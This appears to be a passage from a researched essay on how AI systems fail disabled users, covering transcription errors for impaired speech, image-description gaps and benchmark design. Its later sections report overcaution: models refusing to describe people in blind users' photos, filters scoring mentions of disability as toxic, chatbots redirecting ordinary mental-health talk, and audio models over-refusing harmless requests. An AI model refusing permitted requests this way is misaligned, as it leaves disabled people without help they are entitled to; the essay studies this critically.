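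The newer *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) looks more encouraging, with evaluation metrics in more than 90% of 100 cards from the same website. Only about a fifth of the cards covered interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its outputs. The study's sample and definitions differ too much from the earlier study's to show a trend, and a card can include a metric without breaking it down by group.

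Only 639 cards in Liang and colleagues' sample had an environmental section, and software had written about 85% of those sections automatically when it built the model. Developers will apparently report a figure when it takes them no effort. A tool that ran a standard set of disability-related prompts and added the results to the card might therefore lead to more reporting than appealing to developers' consciences, though it would cover only tests that don't need human participants.

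Liang and colleagues also tested whether documentation affects users. One of them wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The team then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models as a comparison group. Weekly downloads rose by 29% in one batch of 16 models, with no significant change in the comparison group. The cards made no clear difference in the other batch of 26, possibly because of the Thanksgiving holiday. At most, this shows that people choose better documented models more often, not that developers improve a model after describing its faults.

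Accessibility reports are a closer comparison, since they describe how well products serve disabled people. University librarians have been checking these reports for years because they are responsible for making the databases they buy accessible. *Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation* (DeLancey, 2015) compared 17 companies' reports with automated scans of their websites. Of the 189 entries the software could check, 37 (19.6%) were wrong, and 16 of the 17 reports had at least one discrepancy. The scans covered only three pages of each site, so they probably missed some errors.

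Manual checks gave worse results. For *Filling the Gap in Database Usability* (Willis and O'Reilly, 2020), a trained graduate student tested databases with a keyboard and a screen reader. Of the 227 databases that came with a report, only 10 fully matched it, while 138 differed from it on one criterion and 79 on two or more. Databases with a report scored somewhat better for accessibility (74%) than the 124 without one (67%). The reports may have encouraged improvements, or companies that already cared about accessibility may have been more likely to write them.

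Honest reports don't guarantee repairs either. Zavala and Reidsma (2020), in *Trust, But Verify*, spent about 90 minutes checking products from seven companies and found that every one had problems its report had left out. Oxford University Press had been fairly candid, admitting in 2017 to missing image descriptions and to areas that people could not reach by keyboard, but those faults were still there more than two years later.

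Companies have at least become more willing to publish. DeLancey found only one report out of 17 on a company's website, and one company took nine months to supply its report. Tucker, Rall and Ireton (2026), in *Voluntary Product Accessibility Templates*, looked for reports from 15 academic publishers and database companies, found 13 online and quickly received the other two by email. They did not test whether the reports were accurate, and they concluded from interviews that people see the reports more as marketing than as rigorous documentation. One of the four librarians they interviewed said that a company issued a new report after the Library Accessibility Alliance posted a test of its product, and that some of the problems had improved when the librarian compared the product with the new report.

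That is a single anecdote, but it fits with Gender Shades. In both cases outsiders ran the test and named the company. The skeptic is right that a developer's own unchecked figures are a poor way to change its conduct. But this supports a different requirement as much as it supports having none. Most of the gaps in model cards exist because nobody makes developers fill them, and a rule could do so. It could also make developers release enough of their prompts and grading methods for outsiders to repeat the test. Barocas and colleagues point out that when the news organization ProPublica evaluated a program that predicts reoffending, it published its data and code, and many researchers used them to examine its conclusions. Developers may resist releasing their prompts and methods for fear of helping competitors, and a company can train its model on prompts once they are public. An auditor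 could get around the training problem by keeping some prompts secret.

### What would change a skeptic's mind

Records of injuries would weaken the objection that refusals and errors affecting disabled users belong in an accessibility report rather than a safety report. If hospitals or regulators documented people who took the wrong dose because a chatbot misread a label, or who could not get urgent help because it refused their request, these failures would plainly belong in a safety report. The objection would look stronger if years of complaints described only inconveniences.

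Resolving the dispute over which groups to include would require a study that compares gaps in refusal and error rates by disability, age, dialect, literacy and income, using the same tasks and systems. If atypical speech and blind people's photographs produced the largest gaps, developers would have a good reason to start there. If dialect produced gaps just as large, a rule for disabled users alone would be hard to defend, although a supporter could add dialect to the rule.

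An experiment could test whether publication changes what companies do. Researchers could measure refusal and error rates by user group for 60 AI products, then randomly divide the products into three sets of 20. They would publish the results for one set with the companies' names, send the results for another privately to the developers, and keep the rest to themselves. A year later they would test all 60 again, using some of the original prompts and some new ones. If the named companies improved no more than those that got their results privately, publication would have added nothing to testing. If they improved only on the original prompts, the skeptic would be right about cosmetic fixes. A large improvement on the new prompts, found only among the named companies, would be strong evidence against the skeptic.

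## Error rates for disabled users in speech, image and text systems

Separate rates are worth publishing only if some of them differ from the average. A low average can hide a very high rate in a small group, but the examples so far have used hypothetical groups. Researchers have looked for real groups with high rates mainly in speech recognition, where they can compare a transcript with what the person said. They have less evidence about photographs, and their studies of typed questions mostly measure something other than errors.

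### Invented text in transcripts of people with aphasia

Whisper, a speech recognizer that OpenAI released in September 2022, sometimes wrote sentences that nobody had spoken. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened to people with aphasia. They split interviews from the research archive AphasiaBank into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from a control group without speech impairments.

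The researchers ran every segment through Whisper twice in April and May 2023. Invented text usually changed from one run to the next, so they used a program to find segments with two different transcripts and more words than the person had said, then checked these by hand. In one segment, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript went on to describe softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second described sticks dipped in egg wash.

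Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the aphasia segments and 1.2% of the control segments. When the researchers matched the two groups on age, gender, education and other characteristics, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%. The true rates were probably higher, because the method missed invented text that Whisper produced both times it transcribed a segment.

The combined rate of 1.4% hardly obscures this difference, but an average word error rate would not show how serious the mistakes were. Koenecke and colleagues judged that 38% of the transcripts with invented text contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up relationship or a false health condition. One speaker described a call to the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". A reader can guess that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins", but has no way of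 knowing that an invented sentence is false.

Pauses seem to explain much of the gap. On average, 41% of an aphasia segment contained no speech or only very faint speech, compared with 15% of a control segment, and longer pauses made invented text more likely. Once the researchers allowed for pauses and the number of words, aphasia itself was only weakly linked to invented text. This supports grouping results by how people speak, since a person without aphasia who pauses for a long time may have the same problem.

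After OpenAI updated Whisper in November 2023, the researchers retested the 187 segments that had produced invented text. Twelve still did, nine from speakers with aphasia and three from the control group. If no other segments produced invented text, the rates would have been about 0.17% and 0.04%, nearly closing the gap in percentage points but raising the ratio between the groups from 1.4 to about 4. But 12 segments are too few to establish a ratio, and the researchers retested only a small sample of the segments that had been clean before.

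Recognizers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced no comparable invented text on the same 187 segments. The comparison favored these recognizers because the segments were ones on which Whisper had failed. *CrisperWhisper* (2024) also used the AphasiaBank recordings, to test a modified version of Whisper. The modified version produced no harmful invented text but got stuck repeating itself on 10 recordings. The developers fixed this by deleting any piece of text that supposedly took less than a twentieth of a second to say.

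Whisper can still invent text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues, in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. This figure doesn't show how people with aphasia fare today, because a recording without speech is different from a pause mid-sentence. Finding out would require repeating the AphasiaBank comparison with current recognizers. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators report a hallucination rate and a harmful hallucination rate, which would make such comparisons routine.

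### Two correct transcripts of a stutter

To count errors in stuttered speech, an evaluator has to decide what the correct transcript is. If someone says "I I want to go" and a recognizer writes "I want to go", the transcript matches the words the person intended but omits one of the five words they said, which is a word error rate of 20%. Someone dictating an email would prefer the shorter version, while a speech therapist might need the longer one.

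Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 open-source recognizers both ways on 3,430 samples from interviews with people who stutter. These are the results for five of them:

| Recognizer | Word error rate, intended words | Word error rate, words as spoken |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | 13.9% | 22.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.1% | 25.0% |
| NVIDIA FastConformer | 25.6% | 25.5% |
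| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4% | 17.2% |
| SpeechBrain CRDNN | 72.8% | 66.0% |

NVIDIA CTC ranked first of the 11 systems when scored against the words as spoken, and fifth when scored against the intended words. A company selling it for dictation could publish the 17.2% error rate without saying which transcript it had used, and customers who stutter would get much worse service than they expected.

Some of the differences scored as errors are trivial, such as "20 percent" where the reference transcript had "twenty percent". Others destroy the meaning. When one person stuttered over "I had therapy", the recognizer with the best score for intended words wrote "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat."

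Toyin and colleagues did not test fluent speech, so their figures don't show how many of the errors were due to stuttering. Two other studies compared stuttered speech with fluent speech. *Lost in Transcription* (2024) tested six recognizers on recordings of people who stutter and on a synthetic voice that spoke the same words fluently. A synthetic voice is also cleaner than a recorded interview, so this comparison could overstate the effect of stuttering.

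Sridhar and Wu (2025), in *J-j-j-just Stutter*, used podcasts with people who stutter instead of a synthetic voice. Whisper did significantly worse on stuttered speech than on fluent speech, particularly on repeated sounds like the one in the title. There is good evidence that recognizers make more errors when people stutter, but the size of the difference is less certain because it depends on the recognizer, the type of stutter and the choice of transcript.

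### Dysarthria in commercial systems

The differences are much larger for dysarthria. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial systems on September 17 and 18, 2025. Four were ordinary speech recognizers, and four were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 that accept audio. The 732 recordings came from eight people with dysarthria due to cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles.

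| Severity of dysarthria | Speakers | Lowest word error rate | GPT-4o | Highest word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% (GPT-4o) | 0.9% | 7.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% (Whisper) | 17.9% | 31.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% (AssemblyAI) | 60.1% | 68.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

GPT-4o's average error rate over all 732 recordings works out to 29.7%, which is far from its rate at any level of severity. Error rates also varied within the severe group, where the average across the eight systems was 49.3% for one member and 77.5% for another.

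Eight speakers are a small sample, and Alsayegh and Masood left out the seven people without dysarthria in the same collection. They instead compared their results with the word error rates below 5% that recognizers usually achieve on typical speech in other collections. Differences in recording quality could explain part of the gap, but the leading systems got only 1% or 2% of words wrong for the speakers with mild dysarthria, which suggests that the recordings were good enough and that the speech itself caused most of the errors.

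An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. Alsayegh and Masood cite one estimate that dysarthria affects 170 people in every 100,000. If people with dysarthria spoke 0.17% of the words a voice assistant processes, and it got 50% of their words wrong and 5% of everyone else's, its overall word error rate would be only 5.08%.

GPT-4o sometimes transcribed severely dysarthric English as words in another language. When the researchers told it to transcribe the English speech word for word, its error rate for the severe group fell from 60.1% to as low as 52.9%. Similar instructions gave the Gemini models no consistent benefit and made Gemini 2.5 Pro less accurate for speakers with milder dysarthria. A developer that tested the instruction only on the severe group could have made transcription worse for the other groups.

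OpenAI and Google have released newer models since then, so these figures may overstate the errors of their current products. But newer designs don't automatically solve the problem. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) describes an attempt to improve such models by training them to use context along with the audio. In tests on 11,218 recordings, the training corrected between a sixth and a fifth of the words that the systems had missed because of mispronounced consonants or vowels. In one model, Voxtral-Small, new errors canceled out the gains.

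### The Speech Accessibility Project

Until 2023, the largest public collection of dysarthric speech in English suitable for standardized tests had only 22 hours from 16 people. The University of Illinois now runs the Speech Accessibility Project, which records people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a history of stroke, and holds competitions in recognizing their speech.

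*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first competition, which used about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. The final ranking compared systems from 22 teams on recordings of 50 speakers. Neither the speakers nor their sentences were in the training data. Whisper large-v2, without special training, had a word error rate of 17.82%. Twelve teams did better, and the winner's error rate was 8.11%.

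The organizers scored the systems generously. For each recording, they compared the system's output against transcripts with and without hesitations and self-corrections, and used the lower error rate. They also capped each recording's error rate at 100%, although inserted words can push the uncapped rate higher.

The winner's error rate also varied widely among speakers with Parkinson's disease, averaging 9.6% with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Since an error rate can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the average means that some speakers had rates far above the average.

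Zheng and colleagues also give an example of how the word error rate can mislead. One system transcribed "how do you spell exercise" as "how do you feel exercise", which gets one word in five wrong and changes the meaning. Another transcribed it as "how to spell exercise", which has two errors but keeps the meaning. On a separate score for meaning, the first transcript got 42% and the second got 90%.

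In 2026 the project held a second competition. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) describe the entry from their company, Eloky. They mainly report the character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words and is usually lower, because a misspelled word may have only one wrong letter. On the first hidden test set, their best entry got 7.81% of characters and 11.69% of words wrong, compared with 15.26% and 21.53% for the organizers' baseline system.

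An overall error rate for "impaired speech" depends heavily on who is in the test. The winner of the first competition got only 8.11% of words wrong. The higher error rate in the second doesn't necessarily mean the technology got worse, because the mix of speakers was different. People with Parkinson's disease supplied about three-quarters of the speech in the first competition's test data. In the second, they were only 13 of the 193 speakers in the hidden test sets, and most of the others had ALS or cerebral palsy.

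Nguyen and colleagues then looked at 124 speakers whom their model had not heard in training. They sorted the speakers by how many errors an ordinary version of Whisper made on their speech, and tested another recognizer, Parakeet, before and after training it on the project's recordings. The character error rates below are for sentences that did not appear in the training data:

| Whisper's error rate for the speaker | Speakers | Parakeet before training | Parakeet after training |
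|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 5% to 15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 15% to 30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% |
| **All speakers** | **124** | **9.9%** | **6.4%** |

The extra training narrowed the difference between the easiest and hardest groups from about 50 percentage points to 29. The error rate for about a fifth of the speakers was still almost five times the 6.4% average. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether people could use transcripts with that many errors.

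Error rates varied much less when speakers were grouped by diagnosis. On a smaller panel of 41 speakers, the company's model had a character error rate of 4.8% for people with Parkinson's disease and 8.6% for people who had had a stroke, with the other conditions in between. Only four of the speakers had had a stroke, so even that difference is uncertain. Grouping speakers by another recognizer's errors is bound to produce larger gaps, but those are also the gaps an engineer most needs to see. These larger gaps support Trewin's doubts about treating disability as a simple variable.

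Error rates also depend on whether the test sentences appeared in the training data. For new speakers, the trained model got 2.6% of characters wrong on sentences from its training data and 6.4% on new ones. Before training, Parakeet had done worse on the first group (16.2% against 9.9%), so those sentences were not easier to begin with. A developer that tested its system on sentences from the training data could report less than half the error rate that users would get in ordinary conversation.

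The results show large differences among people with impaired speech and real progress in recognizing it. Neither competition included people without disabilities, so the results don't show how far the best systems are from serving disabled and non-disabled people equally well.

### Photographs and captions

For photographs, one of the few direct comparisons is Massiceti and colleagues' *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2024). CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, matches images with text, and developers have built many other systems on it. The researchers tested how well 25 versions of CLIP identified objects and found that accuracy was, on average, 15 percentage points lower on images taken by blind and low-vision people than on images from the web. CLIP had trouble with poor lighting and with objects designed for disabled people. Chatbots now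 use much newer image models, so these results don't show how large the gap is in current products.

In *The AI Quagmire*, Silverman, Whistler and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,070 disabled and 665 nondisabled Americans for the American Foundation for the Blind between July and October 2025. All respondents used AI at least occasionally. About 44% of the disabled respondents had used it to describe images, compared with 26% of the nondisabled respondents.

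One respondent asked an AI tool to read the directions on a tube of skin medication, and it told them to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The mistake was obvious because tubes don't contain tablets. Another respondent used AI to read tax forms that didn't work with a screen reader, and avoided serious filing mistakes only by checking with a human.

The survey asked whether mistakes by three kinds of AI had ever hurt people or made their lives harder. Silverman and colleagues give the number who described such harm. Dividing by the approximate number of users of each kind gives these shares:

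| Kind of AI | Disabled users who described harm | Nondisabled users who described harm |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistants and dictation | 121 (about 13%) | 76 (about 13%) |
| Captions | 72 (about 16%) | 15 (about 6%) |
| Image descriptions | 91 (about 19%) | 15 (about 9%) |

These figures measure how many people remembered a harmful mistake, not how often the AI was wrong. A person who asks for 50 image descriptions a day has more chances to encounter a mistake than one who asks for two a month. The same mistake can also do more harm to a blind person than to someone who can look at the picture. The survey covered only people who use AI, so it missed anyone who had stopped using it.

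The equal figures for voice assistants show how an average for disabled people can mislead. Only 31 of the 1,735 respondents reported a speech disability, so the 13% mostly reflects people with typical speech. In their comments, deaf people and people with speech disabilities described especially strong frustration at being repeatedly misunderstood.

Users' opinions of accuracy are a poor substitute for measurement. Disabled people were more likely than others to rate image descriptions as "mostly accurate" (56% versus 46%), but less likely to say so about captions (51% versus 59%). Silverman and colleagues suggest that disabled people find it easier to detect mistakes in captions than in image descriptions. This is plausible, since a garbled caption often makes no sense, while a wrong image description can be fluent. If so, blind people may trust image descriptions more than captions while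 being less able to catch the errors in them.

An evaluator could measure the errors directly by collecting photographs of medicine packets from blind and sighted people, asking a chatbot for the dose, and having a pharmacist check the answers. Repeating the test with a carefully framed picture of each packet would show how many errors were due to the photograph and how many to the label.

### Typed questions that mention a disability

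For typed questions, researchers have usually built a breakdown in the first of the three ways, by adding a disability to the prompt. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) did this on a large scale. GPT-4o wrote questions on education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, and the researchers removed unsuitable ones, leaving 234 neutral questions. They then made nine versions of each, one for each category of disability, for a total of 2,106.

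They then put all the questions to 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and many smaller ones. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, marked each answer out of 10 for relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity. Three people marked a sample of 1,200 answers, and the model's marks agreed closely with theirs.

In 48% of question pairs about speech impairments, the answer to the disability version got a mark at least 5% lower. Panda and colleagues describe this figure as a drop in factual accuracy, but the mark covers more than accuracy, and a fall from 8 to 7 counts as much as a fall from 8 to 2. For Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, the two models whose average marks the paper prints, answers to questions about vision, hearing and speech impairments averaged between 6.8 and 8.0 in every subject, which is well short of a collapse in quality.

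| Disability in the question | Share of pairs with a lower mark |
|---|---|
| Speech | 47.6% |
| Neurological | 42.5% |
| Hearing | 42.2% |
| Mobility | 42.1% |
| Genetic and developmental | 41.1% |
| Mental health and behavioral | 37.2% |
| Learning | 37.1% |
| Vision | 37.0% |
| Sensory and cognitive | 36.2% |

Chance alone would produce some of these differences. If a model answered both versions equally well and a judge gave every answer either 7 or 8 at random, the neutral answer would get 8 and the other 7 in a quarter of the pairs. The model would then score 25% on this measure with no bias. The researchers could have measured the actual level of chance variation by comparing pairs of neutral questions with the same meaning.

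The result also depends on the threshold. In a check on Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of pairs showed a drop of at least 5%, but only 12% showed a drop of at least 20%. The paper's main table gives 45% for the same model at the 5% threshold, so its exact percentages are uncertain.

The average mark was lower for disability questions in all 21 models, so chance does not fully explain the difference. Some answers were plainly wrong. Models recommended captions to people with visual impairments and screen readers to people with hearing impairments, and one invented a credit card program for people with mental health conditions. If Panda and colleagues had counted such answers separately, readers would have had an error rate they could interpret.

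But a lower mark doesn't necessarily mean that a model treats disabled people worse, because the two questions in a pair often ask for different things. One pair adds "as a person with Speech Impairments" to the neutral question "How do I plan for an emergency fund?" A speech impairment has little to do with saving money, so it isn't clear what a better answer would contain. A model could lose marks for ignoring the disability if it repeats its general advice, or for irrelevance if it adds advice about speech devices.

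Real users would seldom write such a question. Someone who stammers might ask, "Which banks let me open a savings account without a phone call?", a request that depends on the disability but never mentions it. In other pairs, the person asking isn't disabled. One question comes from parents who want to help their children learn at home, and its disability version asks about children with vision impairments. A bad answer would matter to those families, but it would not show that the model serves disabled users worse.

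Template questions also remove most of the differences between people's messages. All the questions are in tidy English, without dyslexic spelling or the abbreviations used by someone who selects each letter with a switch. The researchers asked only one question at a time, so they could not see whether a user could correct a mistaken assumption in the next message. Templates are useful for finding faults worth investigating, but a rate based on them applies only to the template questions.

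### Stereotypes and omissions

In *Who's Asking?*, Panda, Hari and colleagues (2025) gave the AccessEval questions to eight open models and told them to guess the writer's gender, income, education, location and cultural background. They counted how often the models made a guess and how the guesses changed when a question mentioned a disability. Neither this study nor a second related one from 2025 measured whether disabled users get wrong answers.

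On average, the models guessed on 58.6% of the neutral questions. Mentioning a disability made little difference to how often they guessed, except in Llama 3.3 70B, which guessed 12 percentage points more often, but it could change the guesses themselves a lot. When questions mentioned a sensory or cognitive disorder, Llama 3.2 3B guessed that the writer was male only 6.4% of the time.

*Who's Asking?* instructed the models to choose one option in every category, so a high rate of guessing partly reflects that instruction. Like the bias benchmark in Anthropic's system cards, the study measures what models assume about people. Those assumptions could affect a model's advice, for instance if it recommends cheaper treatments to people it assumes are poor, but the study did not test for such effects.

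Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Left Behind?*, asked 17 models 35 general questions, such as how workplaces could become more accessible, and counted how many of nine disability categories each answer covered. Average coverage ranged from 44% of the categories for a small Qwen model to 64% for GPT-4.1. Most models usually mentioned vision, hearing and mobility, but few mentioned speech impairments in more than about 30% of their answers.

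This could matter to an employer who relies on a chatbot to plan an office, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the advice, and a short answer about ramps may be more useful than a list of nine conditions. The researchers also limited answers to 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, which favors models that write briefly. Dash and colleagues used a second model to check the judging, but the ranking still has a weak basis because GPT-4.1, which came first, also wrote the original pool of questions and acted as a judge.

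The three studies are not independent evidence either. Srikant Panda is an author of all three, and they use the same nine categories of disability. If those categories poorly reflect how people use chatbots, all three studies have the same weakness.

### Evidence by interaction mode

Put together by interaction mode, the results are very uneven:

| Interaction mode | Difference found | Where it stands |
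|---|---|---|
| Severely dysarthric speech | More than half of words wrong in eight commercial systems, against a usual rate below 5% for typical speech | Special training reduces errors considerably, but many remain |
| Mildly dysarthric speech | Leading systems got 1% to 2% of words wrong | Little sign of a gap, though from only two speakers |
| Stuttered speech | Recognizers do worse than on fluent speech | The best of 11 open recognizers still got 14% of intended words wrong |
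| Speech with aphasia | Invented text in 1.7% of segments, against 1.2% | Much rarer by December 2023, with no later comparison of the two groups |
| Blind people's photographs | CLIP was 15 percentage points less accurate | Users report serious mistakes by newer tools, but the survey gives no rates |
| Typed questions that mention a disability | Somewhat lower marks in AccessEval | The questions differ too much to show how often disabled users get wrong answers |

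The claim that averages hide large differences is well supported for severe dysarthria, less well supported for aphasia, where the measured gap was small, and unproven for typed questions. Older evidence on blind people's photographs also supports it, but figures for CLIP can't be assumed to hold for a chatbot released in 2026.

None of these studies measured errors in messages people composed with a switch, compared the answers people get when they use a chatbot through a screen reader, or followed a deafblind person using braille. For screen readers, the useful measure is how many tasks people complete, but a switch can also change the text that reaches the model. Someone who needs several seconds to select each letter might type "pills w food?" where another person would write two full sentences, and the model would have to answer correctly with much less information.

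## Refusals that fall on disabled users, and the people refusals protect

A short message such as "pills w food?" could also lead to a refusal if the model can't tell an ordinary question about a prescription from a sign of overdose. Researchers have studied refusals of disabled users' requests much less than errors in the answers these users receive. In the best documented case, a developer deliberately restricted how its model handled photographs of people.

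### Faces in Be My AI

In March 2023 OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to Be My Eyes, an organization that builds tools for blind people. Together they developed Be My AI, which describes photographs that blind people take with their phones. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it until early August. By September it had 16,000 testers, who asked for about 25,000 descriptions a day.

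According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the model refused to identify people in photographs more than 98% of the time. OpenAI tested this on pictures of celebrities, members of Congress and employees, and counted the refusals as a success. There is a good reason for such a rule, since without it a man could photograph a stranger on a train and learn her name.

The testers instead wanted to know what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces*, a blog post from September 18, 2023, told them that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave them out of descriptions for privacy reasons, and might refuse some photographs altogether. These limits made it hard for blind people to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for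 facial recognition*, which draws on a New York Times report, adds that Be My AI had described people until OpenAI turned the feature off.

Suppose a blind woman photographs a guest at her sister's wedding. "A man with a gray beard, laughing" describes him, and "your cousin Paul" identifies him. The description tells her only what every sighted guest can see, while a name could help a stranger find him. OpenAI trained its model to refuse not only to identify people but also to answer questions about sensitive traits such as age and race. Sighted guests can guess Paul's age at a glance, so the second refusal keeps the blind woman from learning something they can see.

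Sighted guests can also recognize their own cousins. Be My AI could give the blind woman the same ability by comparing the photo with pictures of relatives who had agreed to this. However, OpenAI's refusals also covered questions about whether two photographs show the same person. The company wrote that it hoped to find a way for blind people to identify others "just like sighted people do", while addressing concerns about privacy and bias.

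The 98% figure covers only requests that OpenAI wanted the model to refuse, so it doesn't measure how many descriptions testers lost. The card lists no test of how often the model mistakenly refused harmless requests about people. If a tenth of the testers' photographs showed a person, and the system left out the face in half of those, blind people would have lost 1,250 descriptions a day and the figure would still be 98%.

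OpenAI planned an exception that would let the Be My Eyes product describe faces and people without naming them. It also left open whether visually impaired users should receive "special consideration" in its rules on images of people. The 2023 documents don't show when the exception took effect or how today's products handle faces.

Other companies had their own rules in 2023. The Decoder found that Google's chatbot, Bard, deleted photographs of people, while Google Lens, its visual search tool, correctly identified OpenAI's chief executive. Microsoft's Bing Chat blurred faces but suggested websites where the user could look for the person. These refusals withheld descriptions from blind users but did little to protect anyone's identity.

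*VISTA* (2026) reports how often six later models declined to answer questions about a person in a photograph. GPT-4o-mini declined about 1% of the time, Qwen2-VL between 35% and 51%, and Phi-3.5-Vision between 49% and 65%, depending on the ethnicity of the person pictured. Qwen2-VL refused most often for Asian people (50.8%, against 36.6% for white people). If blind users got similar results, an Asian family's photos would produce more refusals than a white family's. But the reason given for refusing was often that people shouldn't be judged by their appearance, so some of the questions may have required more than a description.

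### Filters that score mentions of disability

Many online services use toxicity filters, programs that estimate how abusive text is. OpenAI used similar classifiers to monitor the text people sent to GPT-4V, and also scored any writing it found in images. A filter that reacts to the word "deaf" could therefore block a harmless request even if the model would have answered it.

*Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (Hutchinson et al., 2020) tested Perspective, a Google tool for moderating online comments that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. It gave "I am a person" a score of 0.08, "I am a deaf person" 0.44 and "I am a person with mental illness" 0.62. A website that blocked every comment scoring above 0.5 would have blocked the sentence about mental illness.

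The effect was much smaller in a broader test. The researchers took 1,000 sentences from Reddit and replaced "he" or "she" with phrases about disabled people. Phrases that published guidelines recommend, such as "a blind person", raised the average score by only 0.007. Phrases the guidelines advise against, such as "an insane person", raised it by 0.057. A rise of 0.007 would seldom push a comment over a threshold, although the effect was stronger for some types of disability. One likely cause is the text that such filters learn from. In a public set of online comments, human raters had labeled as toxic 21% of the comments that mentioned mental illness, compared with 8% overall. Many of the comments that mentioned mental illness also discussed guns, homelessness or drugs.

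*Automated Ableism* (Venkit, Srinath and Wilson, 2023) describes a similar experiment, which swapped different words into sentences from Reddit and Twitter. One version of a filter called Toxic-BERT gave an average score of 0.48 to sentences with terms such as "deaf", "autistic" and "mentally handicapped". Sentences with clinical terms such as "hearing loss" averaged 0.10, and those with terms for nondisabled people averaged 0.08. A person who writes "I am deaf" might therefore get a higher score than one who writes "I have hearing loss", but the 0.48 average doesn't show how much outdated phrases like "mentally handicapped" raised it.

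These experiments measured how filters score text. Neither tested a chatbot or compared disabled people's messages with other people's, so they only suggest that disabled users might get more refusals.

Filters can also miss abuse directed at disabled people. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2025), 130 disabled people rated the toxicity of comments from a set of 200, most of them ableist, on a ten-point scale. They gave the ableist comments an average of 7.07, while three commercial filters averaged 2.46. A developer could reduce wrongful blocking by making its filter more lenient, but disabled people would then see even more of these comments.

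### Refusals in conversations about mental health

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support. Thirteen of the users had experienced a refusal. The researchers then interviewed six users and ten professionals.

One of the six, who manages a disability, used ChatGPT for company and to save energy for people in her life. She objected to refusals that suggested a walk outside or time in nature, saying "there's a lot of ableism built in". She also worried that calling a crisis line could bring the police to her door. Another user, making conversation, mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older. The chatbot told him to see a doctor, which he found infantilizing.

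Other users came to appreciate a refusal. One was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it was right. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis center, so he could follow the advice. The professionals mostly supported referring people to human care, because nobody can predict how a person in crisis will interpret a chatbot's answer. California law also requires companion chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services.

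These interviews help explain why the same refusal can protect one person and hurt another. They don't show how often either happens, or whether disabled users get more refusals. The participants volunteered, and the researchers drew the survey's examples mainly from online complaints.

A refusal rate also leaves out how a model refuses. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 16 models' responses to 200 harmful requests and found that most models justified their refusals mainly on ethical grounds. They warn that moral criticism could shame people in sensitive situations, though they studied the wording of refusals, not users' reactions.

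### Refusals of spoken requests

Someone with dysarthria might ask a voice assistant how to make a balm at home, and it might transcribe "balm" as "bomb". If the person can't type, they may have no easy way to correct it. No one seems to have measured how often this kind of mistake leads to a refusal.

*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that accept audio for over-refusal. It paired spoken requests that sound harmful with background noise that makes them innocent, such as the sounds of an emergency response or a kitchen. The models' average refusal rates ranged from 17.8% to 66.2%. The requests were chosen because they were likely to be wrongly refused, so these rates can't be compared with the 0.34% that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1.

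All the voices were synthetic and so clear that Whisper transcribed them with a word error rate of only 2.64%. The researchers varied the speed, emotion and gender of the voices, but the effects differed between models. Faster speech led to more refusals by Gemini 2.5 and fewer by MiMo-V2-Omni. Dysarthria or a stammer would plausibly change refusal rates too, but this experiment can't show by how much or in which direction.

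### The nearest thing to a direct measurement

No published study appears to compare how often chatbots refuse real disabled users with how often they refuse other people. Researchers have suitable methods for this. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, compares refusal rates by the nationality, religion and gender of the group a prompt mentions.

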